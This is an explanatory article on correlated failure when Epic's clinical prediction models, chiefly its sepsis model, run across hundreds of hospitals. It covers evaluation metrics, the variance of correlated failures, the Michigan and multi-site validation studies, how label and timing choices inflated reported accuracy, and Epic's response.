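# Correlated failure when one vendor's AI model is used by hundreds of institutions

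## How one model comes to run in hundreds of hospitals, and what correlated failure means

Failures are correlated when they strike several institutions together more often than they would if each institution failed independently. Engineers and insurers have long worried about such failures, and artificial intelligence has renewed the worry because one vendor can supply the same predictive model to hundreds of institutions. When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components, researchers call the situation a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a whole region with one crop. American hospitals are probably the best place to study it. Hundreds of them run prediction models from the same software company, and hospitals record what later happened to each patient, so outsiders can check the predictions against the outcomes.

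### From health record to alert

The company is Epic Systems, of Verona, Wisconsin, whose main product is an electronic health record, the software in which doctors and nurses enter orders, notes, drugs, vital signs and lab results. Epic had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025 and stores more than 325 million patient records (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*). The research firm KLAS, which counts a little differently, gives Epic 43.7% of acute care hospitals, against 21.9% for Oracle Health and 14.7% for MEDITECH (TechTarget, *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*). Epic's customers are larger than average, so its share of hospital beds is higher, at 56.9% according to KLAS data (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*).

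These are shares of the market for record systems. The prediction models reach fewer hospitals, because a hospital can run Epic's software with them switched off, but a hospital that has the software already has most of what it needs to run them. The best-known model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another, the Deterioration Index, predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Others predict readmission, missed appointments and death within a year or so. Epic trains each model on data from a small number of hospitals, as Patel and colleagues describe, and then offers it to health systems either as it stands or after some tuning to local data.

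Version 1 of the sepsis model, from 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up a patient's data with fixed weights and turns the sum into a risk score. Version 2 followed in 2022, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, version 2 was running in 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

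*Predictive DSI* (2025) describes how Epic manages the risks of these models, which it calls predictive decision support interventions (DSIs). Many of the models run inside the hospital's own installation, while others run on Epic's cloud. Epic's staff help each hospital configure the model, which includes making sure that its inputs connect to the right fields in the local record. Epic also supplies tools for testing a model on the hospital's own patients and for detecting drift in its inputs, but running them is largely up to the hospital. If a hospital reports a possible clinical risk, Epic investigates and sends any significant findings to every organization that uses the model.

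Asante, a health system in Oregon, switched on the sepsis and deterioration models at all its hospitals in the same month and described to its staff how the score becomes an alert. The sepsis model uses 80 variables, including diagnoses, recent laboratory results, medication orders and the presence of lines and drains. The score changes as staff enter new data. At the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the software recalculated it every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each patient in the emergency department or in a hospital bed. The hospital has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, and decide who gets the alert and what that person should do. At Asante, the system directs a nurse to an early warning report when the score is 7 or more, and the nurse judges whether the patient needs further assessment.

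Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly skip testing the model on their own patients before using it. This is probably in part because international guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and the model is already in the record system and comes with performance figures from the vendor. Testing it is also a project of its own. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, so that no one acts on its scores, and to budget for a proper validation study and for monitoring afterwards. A small hospital may have nobody to do that work. It may also assume that one of the hundreds of other users has already checked the model.

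### How to tell whether a model works

The answer depends a good deal on the measure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 30 of 125, or 24%. About three in four sepsis alerts are therefore false, even though specificity is 90%.

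Because sepsis is uncommon, the model's false alerts outnumber its true ones, even though it flags a large share of patients with sepsis and only a small share of those without it. If the same model moves to a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 12 true cases and 98 false ones. Its positive predictive value falls to 11% solely because sepsis is rarer there.

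Moving the alert threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, and no threshold avoids both. At a lower threshold, the same model might catch 40 of the 50 cases but flag 285 of the other 950 patients, raising sensitivity to 80% and lowering specificity to 70%. Karandeep Singh, a health informatics researcher who has worked on tests of both versions of the sepsis model, told TechTarget that the choice is between alerting on patients who turn out not to have the condition and failing to alert on patients who do.

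Each hospital chooses its own threshold, so researchers comparing models across hospitals usually prefer a measure that doesn't depend on it, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them (the exception is the 4 against the 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC leaves out the threshold, a model can have a respectable AUROC and still produce a great many false alerts.

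The AUROC also does not depend on calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis and about 20 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 5 do, it overstates the risk fourfold. Dividing every prediction by four would correct this without changing the AUROC, because the order of the patients would stay the same. Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues collected did not report calibration, so much of the evidence on Epic's models concerns only how well they rank patients.

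A model can score well on all of these measures with the developer's patients and badly elsewhere. External validation tests a model on patients from institutions that did not supply the development data. Researchers carried out a rather demanding external validation when they tested Epic's readmission model on 23,116 admissions at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. Local validation has the narrower purpose of finding out whether the model works at a particular site, which tests it on its own patients before or during use.

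### The arithmetic of failing together

Let n be the number of sites that run a model (a site is one institution, or one hospital within a health system). Let p be the probability that the model fails at any one of them in a given period, where failing might mean, say, that sensitivity falls below some acceptable level. Let r be the correlation between any two sites. It is 0 if the sites fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The expected number of failing sites is np, whatever r may be. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that expectation, is

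np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula above is the sum of the sites' variances and covariances. Each of the n sites contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of sites contributes a covariance of r times p(1 − p). Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008) give an equivalent version in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*. They mention that such models are needed in the design of storage systems, whose machines can break down together, and in credit, where borrowers can default together.

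With 500 sites and p = 0.05, the mean is 25 failing sites in every row of this table.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Chance that no site fails | Chance that 100 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.2 | about 49 | about 37% | about 8% |
| 1 | about 109 | 95% | 5% (all 500 at once) |

The formula gives the standard deviations. When r is 0.2, the last two columns also require an assumption about the shape of the distribution. They use the beta-binomial, a common choice in which the failure probability varies from period to period but is the same at every site within a period. The value 0.2 is illustrative, not measured.

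If sites fail independently, between 15 and 35 of them fail in almost every period, and a planner could staff for that. With full correlation, no sites fail in 19 periods out of 20, and every site fails in the remaining one. The middle row is perhaps the most instructive, because a fairly weak correlation of 0.2 multiplies the standard deviation by ten. The increase is this large because there are so many sites, and the formula multiplies r by n − 1. Among 10 sites, the same correlation would increase the standard deviation by only about two thirds.

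Sharing a model doesn't necessarily raise the average failure rate, and may well lower it if one vendor can afford to build a better model than 500 hospitals could build separately. But sharing makes both very bad and very good outcomes more likely. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) illustrates this with an insurer covering 200 risks, each with a 20% chance of costing $1 million. The expected loss is $40 million with or without correlation. But when a shared cause, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, accounts for 30% of the loss probability, the insurer faces a real possibility of losing $100 million in one period, more than twice what it would collect in premiums set at the expected loss.

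It also matters whether the same people bear the errors each time. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three firms that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent job candidates. Each firm's error rate is 20%, but if all three reject the same two people, those two have no job. Similarly, a patient whose sepsis the model misses at one hospital gains little protection from a transfer to another that runs the same model.

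### Three ways for failures to coincide

The formula uses r as an input and does not model the causes of the correlation. In practice, the correlation has at least three sources, which differ in when the trouble starts and who is in a position to notice it.

A defect built into the model reaches a site on the day the site switches the model on. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explained that version 1 of the sepsis model looked accurate partly because it was scoring patients who had already had tests or treatment for sepsis, when their clinicians already suspected it. Singh told TechTarget that part of the problem arose in development, because the developers had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when the physician intervened. Every hospital that installed version 1 inherited that decision. Staff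 have difficulty noticing such a defect because they have never seen the model work without it, and exposing it requires a comparison with what happened to patients.

An outside event works differently, since the model stays the same while the patients change, as they did when Covid-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Statisticians use the term "dataset shift" for a gap between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. A large enough event causes this shift at many sites within weeks. An attentive hospital has a chance of noticing it by comparing its own figures from before and after the event. Not all of the resulting correlation comes from sharing a vendor, because hospitals with rival models would have had the same unusual patients, and some of those models would presumably have gone wrong as well. A common model adds to the correlation because it goes wrong in the same way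 everywhere.

When a vendor updates a model, how closely any resulting failures coincide depends on how the update reaches hospitals. A model with fixed weights in a hospital's own installation stays the same until someone installs a new version, so any trouble is spread over months. A model on the vendor's cloud can change for every customer on the same day. Böhme and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, where many firms depend on a few cloud services and on widely used code libraries such as OpenSSL. The vendor can also send a repair through the channel that delivered the faulty update, or restore the previous version for everyone if it has kept a copy. A defect that has been in the model from the beginning can't be fixed as quickly.

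The causes can also combine. A questionable choice of inputs might do little harm for years and then do a great deal of harm when the mix of patients changes.

### Why the same model fails at one site and works at another

Even when hospitals run an identical model, r is not close to 1, because the model's performance also depends on the site. Patel and colleagues obtained figures for nine hospitals running version 1 of the sepsis model, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than a coin flip, to 0.72.

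Much of the difference comes from the patients. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because such patients have abnormal vital signs and laboratory results for many reasons besides sepsis, which would make the septic ones harder to identify. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 performed better at hospitals where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. They suggest that infections contracted outside the hospital are easier to recognize than those that develop during a long stay.

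Local routine also matters, because hospitals differ in how fast they can get a blood count, which Version 2 needs to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a usable score. These were about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and about 30% at the University of Michigan.

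A hospital that copies its threshold from another hospital may find that the model performs quite differently. At a threshold of 45, Epic's index of the risk of death within a year had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Patel and colleagues report that the same threshold had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% among people aged 65 and over in a health system in the southeastern United States.

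The variance formula uses the same p for every site, but in reality p varies between sites. A defect that ruins the model at a cancer center may be tolerable at a community hospital. If two hospitals each train version 2 on their own patients, they still share its design and its list of possible inputs, but no longer its exact parameters. Mistakes in one hospital's training data therefore affect only that hospital, but every hospital using the model remains exposed to mistakes in the common design.

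## The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

One of Epic's customers ran the first full outside test of version 1. In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, was already running the model, so the team could compare stored scores with what later happened to each patient. They used the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (6.6%) of those hospitalizations.

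The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, plus or minus 0.01. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 hospitalizations without sepsis. In total, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations, and 12% of those involved sepsis.

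### What the alerts amount to in 1,000 hospitalizations

The same rates (33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and 6.6% prevalence) give these numbers for a hospital that admits 1,000 patients:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model catches 22 cases, misses 44 and raises 159 false alarms. This is better than chance, since 181 alerts given at random would reach only about 12 of the 66 patients with sepsis.

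But doctors and nurses also look for sepsis, and most of the 22 were already getting timely antibiotics. Over the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics, or about 5 in every 1,000 hospitalizations. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said that staff would have to evaluate 8 patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). They would have to evaluate about 38 patients to find one with sepsis whom clinicians had been slow to treat.

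The 183 patients whom the model identified and clinicians were slow to treat were 7% of all patients with sepsis. Many people have misread this figure. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), for example, reported that the model identified sepsis in only 7% of the patients whose diagnosis a clinician had missed. Clinicians promptly treated around two-thirds of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, which leaves perhaps 600 whom neither caught in time. The model therefore found roughly a fifth to a quarter of the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, which is still a poor result for nearly 7,000 alerts.

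The false alarms may also distress nurses. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who wrote a commentary on the study, recalled a patient with a fast-moving lung disease who was short of breath and had a rapid heart rate. The sepsis warning seemed to come up two or three times a day, and Habib thought the nurses wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

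Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The developers used billing codes to label which of those patients had sepsis. Wong told MedCity News that this in effect trained the model to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Billing habits differ between hospitals, and even between departments of one hospital. The Michigan team instead counted a patient as septic if the record met the clinical surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

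The developers also dated onset to the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics, so Singh complained that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a model trained this way has little chance to learn what those cases look like.

The model's inputs include orders for antibiotics, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them raises the patient's score. Prasad (2023) calls this incorporation bias, which arises when a model's inputs also help to define the outcome, but notes that the claim about antibiotic orders came from commentary without peer review. A peer-reviewed paper by Michigan researchers has since listed antibiotics among the model's predictors. A doctor's decision to order antibiotics could therefore supply an input to the model, set the time of onset and lead to the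 bill that labeled the patient as septic.

These choices inflate the AUROC most when researchers count predictions made late in a hospital stay. Suppose a patient's score is 3 in the morning. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and the score rises to 9. Within the hour the patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis, and by evening the score is 15. A researcher who takes the highest score of the whole stay records a 15. One who stops when the patient meets the criteria records a 9, which still looks like a successful early warning. Only a researcher who stops at the doctor's first order records the 3, the score the model gave before anyone suspected sepsis.

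### Dropping the predictions made after treatment began

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. Singh was again among the researchers. For each hospitalization, the team took the highest score up to a chosen cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with progressively earlier cut-offs. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, a blood test that is common when doctors suspect sepsis, as signs of treatment.

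| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were right. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave practically no information about the patient's risk.

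The middle row is close to the 0.63 of the 2021 study, which also stopped counting at the onset of sepsis. Even that figure probably overstates the model's value as an early warning, because patients tend to meet the formal criteria after their doctors have begun to act. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, at least one of the four kinds of order came before the patient met the criteria. The median lead was 55 minutes for antibiotics and 46 minutes for blood cultures.

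Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. Stopping at the order for fluids left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.61, while stopping at the order for a blood culture reduced it to 0.53. This fits the idea that the score reflected doctors' suspicion, since doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because an earlier cut-off gives the model less data. The median septic patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on clinicians' behavior, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model,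 which suggests that roughly 0.06 of Epic's drop comes from its reliance on clinicians' behavior and the rest from the harder task of predicting earlier. The simple model also did almost as well as Epic's before the criteria were met, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.62.

An order is only a proxy for suspicion of sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of the septic hospitalizations, and some of those tests may have been fairly routine. If so, the strictest cut-off excludes predictions that could still have informed the doctor, and 0.47 understates the model's performance.

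The measured performance of the replacement model, version 2, also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before onset, and 0.62 for the same patients when every prediction is counted separately.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's statement that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms. Epic also said that a hospital has to analyze and tune the model before using it.

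This is the weakest part of the reply. A committee at Michigan Medicine had chosen the threshold of 6 for the hospital's real alerts, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. More importantly, changing the threshold could not have raised the AUROC from 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more. Hospitals could not adjust the weights in version 1, so the main things they could tune were the threshold and the routine around the alert.

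Epic made a better point when it said that the model, in real use, would probably have identified 183 patients whom the hospital might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team had used the same number to show how little the model added. Over the study's ten and a half months, the model flagged roughly 150 hospitalizations a week, including about four of these patients. Some hospitals might well accept checking that many patients to find four if each check takes a nurse two minutes. The study could not show whether the 183 would have received antibiotics sooner, because it looked back at stored scores and could not observe how staff would have responded.

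Two Epic clinicians wrote in the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the health systems Prisma and North Oaks had seen improvements in sepsis mortality with these tools. After Kamran and colleagues published their paper, an Epic spokesperson cited studies in which the model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

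Patient outcomes can improve even when a model's AUROC is low. A hospital that switches on a sepsis alert often writes a treatment protocol and trains its staff at the same time, and patients may benefit from those changes. Epic's clinicians came close to this view when they wrote that the workflows around the tools are what allow for improved outcomes. Simple before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the other changes. In a promotional piece, Epic (2019) credited early treatment, with help from its model, for a 20% fall in mortality at Lee Health in Florida since 2015. But the tool came out in 2017, according to Aquino (2019), so the period seems to include about two years without it.

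### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. The later Michigan figures support him fairly strongly. With the same patients and the same clinical definition of sepsis, the AUROC is 0.87 when every prediction counts and 0.62 when only predictions made before the patient meets the sepsis criteria count. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the two. The choice of cutoff could therefore account for the entire gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, even if the model worked as well in Ann Arbor as at the three development sites. The billing codes probably contributed too, though it is hard to say how much.

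The gap between the published numbers comes mostly from different definitions, which are not equally good. Epic calls its product the Early Detection of Sepsis model, and a hospital that installs it presumably wants to be alerted to sepsis before its staff suspect it. Predictions made after a doctor orders antibiotics show how well the model agrees with the doctor, but they are of little use to that doctor. Without those predictions, the AUROC at Michigan was between 0.47 and 0.62, depending on how many of the early orders reflected real suspicion. The model therefore failed to help clinicians, which a customer could not have inferred from the range in Epic's documentation.

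Both studies come from a single academic medical center. Version 1 did somewhat better at several other hospitals, though it used the same outcome label and inputs there. Epic has since dropped that label. It trained version 2 to predict sepsis based on a clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### Four years of use before an independent test

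Version 1 is dated 2018, but some hospitals had Epic's sepsis model earlier. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, licensed the model in 2017 and by June was running it in 15 units of five hospitals. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a two-page preprint that Epic later cited in its defense, reported an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score UCHealth was already using.

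That test was not independent, since one of the paper's nine authors worked for Epic. It also used billing codes to determine which patients had sepsis, as Epic had. Even so, it found that among patients with sepsis, the model's score typically reached the threshold 7 hours after the first lactate test. Bennett and colleagues noted that UCHealth's existing sepsis program may already have identified some of these patients.

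Four years passed between June 2017 and the Michigan paper of June 2021, though another group had presented a poster on the model's usefulness at a conference in May 2021. By the time the Michigan paper came out, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model. Part of the delay was because research is ordinarily slow. Michigan's data ended in October 2019, 20 months before the paper was published. The measurement of how much the model relied on treatment did not appear until February 2024, 15 months after Epic had released version 2.

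During those years, customers could see a lot about the model. Epic told reporters that hospital administrators had the full formula and list of inputs on their own systems, and that its customer website, UserWeb, had accuracy figures and information about training. Clinicians could hover over a score to see what had gone into it, and hospitals could use Epic's tool to test the model on their own patients.

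Aquino reports that T. Scott Isbell, a laboratory director at Saint Louis University Hospital, presented Epic's performance figures at a professional meeting in 2019, along with a list of the model's inputs that included various drugs. His hospital had been using the tool since early that year and was still collecting data to see whether it performed as predicted. Epic's report gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4. Michigan later measured 12% at a threshold of 6, even though this value normally rises with the threshold. A difference in how common sepsis was could account for some of the shortfall.

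Epic is therefore right that the model was not secret from its customers, but it was largely closed to everyone else, so outside researchers could neither check the accuracy figures nor warn other hospitals about them. Singh said that without independent evaluation it is hard to know how far to trust a vendor's confidential information sheet (ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*). A customer's own check would have exposed the problem only if it used a different method from Epic's. A hospital that identified sepsis from its billing codes and used each patient's highest score from the whole stay could have gotten a result similar to Epic's and felt reassured. Hundreds of hospitals could have run this check on their own patients and all reached the same wrong conclusion.

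### Whether Epic paid hospitals to adopt the model

In July 2021 the news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The payments came through the Honor Roll, a program Epic started in 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, Epic responded that it did not charge for the sepsis model and that the program was voluntary. Hospitals in the program had to use an early prediction model for sepsis, but it could be another vendor's or their own.

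Epic doesn't deny making the payments, and recipients advertise them. Temple Health announced a grant of $418,000 in 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* reported that NYC Health + Hospitals received $748,000 in 2025. The criteria that year included ease of use for nurses, data exchange and finance, so prediction models can account for only part of any grant.

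There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that Epic paid hospitals specifically to adopt its own sepsis model, though the claim has spread. *A.I. Transparency*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, assumes it is true when it asks students whether Epic should have disclosed "the payments it was making to hospitals to adopt ESM". The evidence does support an indirect incentive. A hospital that wanted the grant needed a sepsis model, and Epic's was free and already part of the record system, while a rival's would have had to be bought and integrated. That probably pushed some hospitals toward Epic's model, but how many is unknown.

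## How the vendor's models did at other hospitals

Michigan's poor result could have been peculiar to Michigan. Two years later, in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The table lists Patel and colleagues' hospital results, ordered from the most sepsis to the least.

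| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

With samples this large, chance could have moved each AUROC by only one or two hundredths, so most of the differences between hospitals are real. Michigan's 0.63 is somewhat below the median of 0.69, but none of the nine reached 0.76, the bottom of the range that Epic had reported.

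Lyons and colleagues concluded that models like this one may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be rarer. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the model's AUROC is strong, at about −0.8, but this is mostly due to hospitals A and B. Among the other seven it is only about −0.2, and the model did much worse at hospital H than at hospital E, even though H had less sepsis. The sepsis rate may therefore matter mainly as a sign of something else about A and B, such as having more patients with cancer or several illnesses.

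A and B also had about 59% of the network's sepsis cases, so most of the patients the model was meant to help were in the two hospitals where it did little better than chance. The unweighted average across the nine hospitals, 0.65, doesn't reflect this.

### The same threshold in Houston and North Carolina

Harris Health, a county health system in Houston, switched on version 1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan paper. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers all 145,885 adult visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. The alert threshold was 6, as at Michigan. The researchers counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within the next six hours, and reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, because half of the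 alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

The 14.7% sensitivity is uncertain. It leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside the six-hour window, and including them would lower the sensitivity to 10%. Elsewhere the paper counts 1,126 timely alerts instead of 550, which would raise it to 21%. All of these figures are low. Some alerts may have been late because Harris Health used a pop-up that appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, so the score may have passed 6 before the alert appeared.

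Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, which caught 1.3% of cases. They describe the model as only marginally better, which seems too harsh because its sensitivity was more than eleven times as high. They argue more convincingly that the alert added little for doctors who were already treating many of these patients. They suspect the model did badly partly because Harris Health's patients, most of whom are Hispanic or Black, differ from those in Epic's development data. This is plausible, but they did not report accuracy for each group.

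In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 62% at the threshold of 6, in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals from June 2019 to December 2020. The figures count scores from the whole admission, including those after treatment had begun, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the Houston study.

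Schertz and colleagues then tested whether the warnings came in time, meaning at least 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. At a threshold of 8, Epic's model had flagged only 20% of the admissions with sepsis by then. It flagged 66% later and 15% never. The median warning came 68 minutes after the cutoff. SIRS, an old checklist based on temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells, flagged 43% in time. But it also flagged 58% of the patients without sepsis, against 27% for Epic's model, and a tool that flags most patients will catch many of them early.

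The same model at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 92% in North Carolina, 33% at Michigan and about 15% in Houston. Much of this spread probably comes from how each study counted, as it did when Kamran and colleagues changed the cut-off time at Michigan. Comparing hospitals within one study, as Lyons and colleagues did, is a safer way to learn how much the hospitals themselves differ.

### Pooling the outside tests

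Patel and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed outside test of Epic's models between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies that gave an AUROC, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The studies from Houston and North Carolina are not among them, presumably because neither gives an AUROC. Five of the models were tested in at least two studies.

| Model | Epic's AUROC | Epic's sites | Outside average (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Lowest and highest | I² |
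|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 3 | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 7 | 0.63, 0.85 | 97.2% |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 1 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 | 0.51, 0.76 | 93.6% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 | 0.54, 0.72 | 99.7% |
| End of life | 0.89 | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 | 0.71, 0.82 | 96.9% |
| No-show | 0.77 | not given | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 2 | 0.58, 0.65 | 98.6% |

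The outside averages come from a random-effects model, which allows each hospital to have its own true AUROC and estimates the mean of those values. It weights each result by 1/(v + τ²), where v is the variance due to chance in that hospital's sample and τ² is the variance of the true values between hospitals. In the sepsis studies, v is tiny compared with τ², so a hospital with 234,000 encounters counts for hardly more than one with 34,000, and the pooled AUROC of 0.65 is almost the same as the plain average of the eleven results. If every hospital had the same true AUROC, the largest samples would get most of the weight.

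The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about that average, but the range to expect for a new hospital is much wider. The eleven sepsis results have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a twelfth hospital could plausibly get anything from about 0.5 to 0.8.

I² (I-squared) is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. A high value means the differences are real, but they may still be small. Suppose two hospitals get AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.81. If each has a standard error of 0.02, chance easily explains the gap and I² is 0. If each has enough patients to bring the standard error down to 0.005, I² is 88% for the same gap. Since most of the samples in the review are very large, values above 93% are not surprising. The column with the lowest and highest results is a better guide to how much hospitals differ, though some of those differences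 come from the researchers' methods and choice of patients.

The averages rest on less independent evidence than the number of patients suggests. All eleven sepsis results come from Michigan and one nine-hospital network. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so the averages probably count many hospital stays twice. The review gives the number of sites as 34 in its abstract and 40 in its text. Its tables have 40 entries, but the University of Michigan appears in six of them and Duke University's main hospital or medical school in two. Counting each of these once gives 34.

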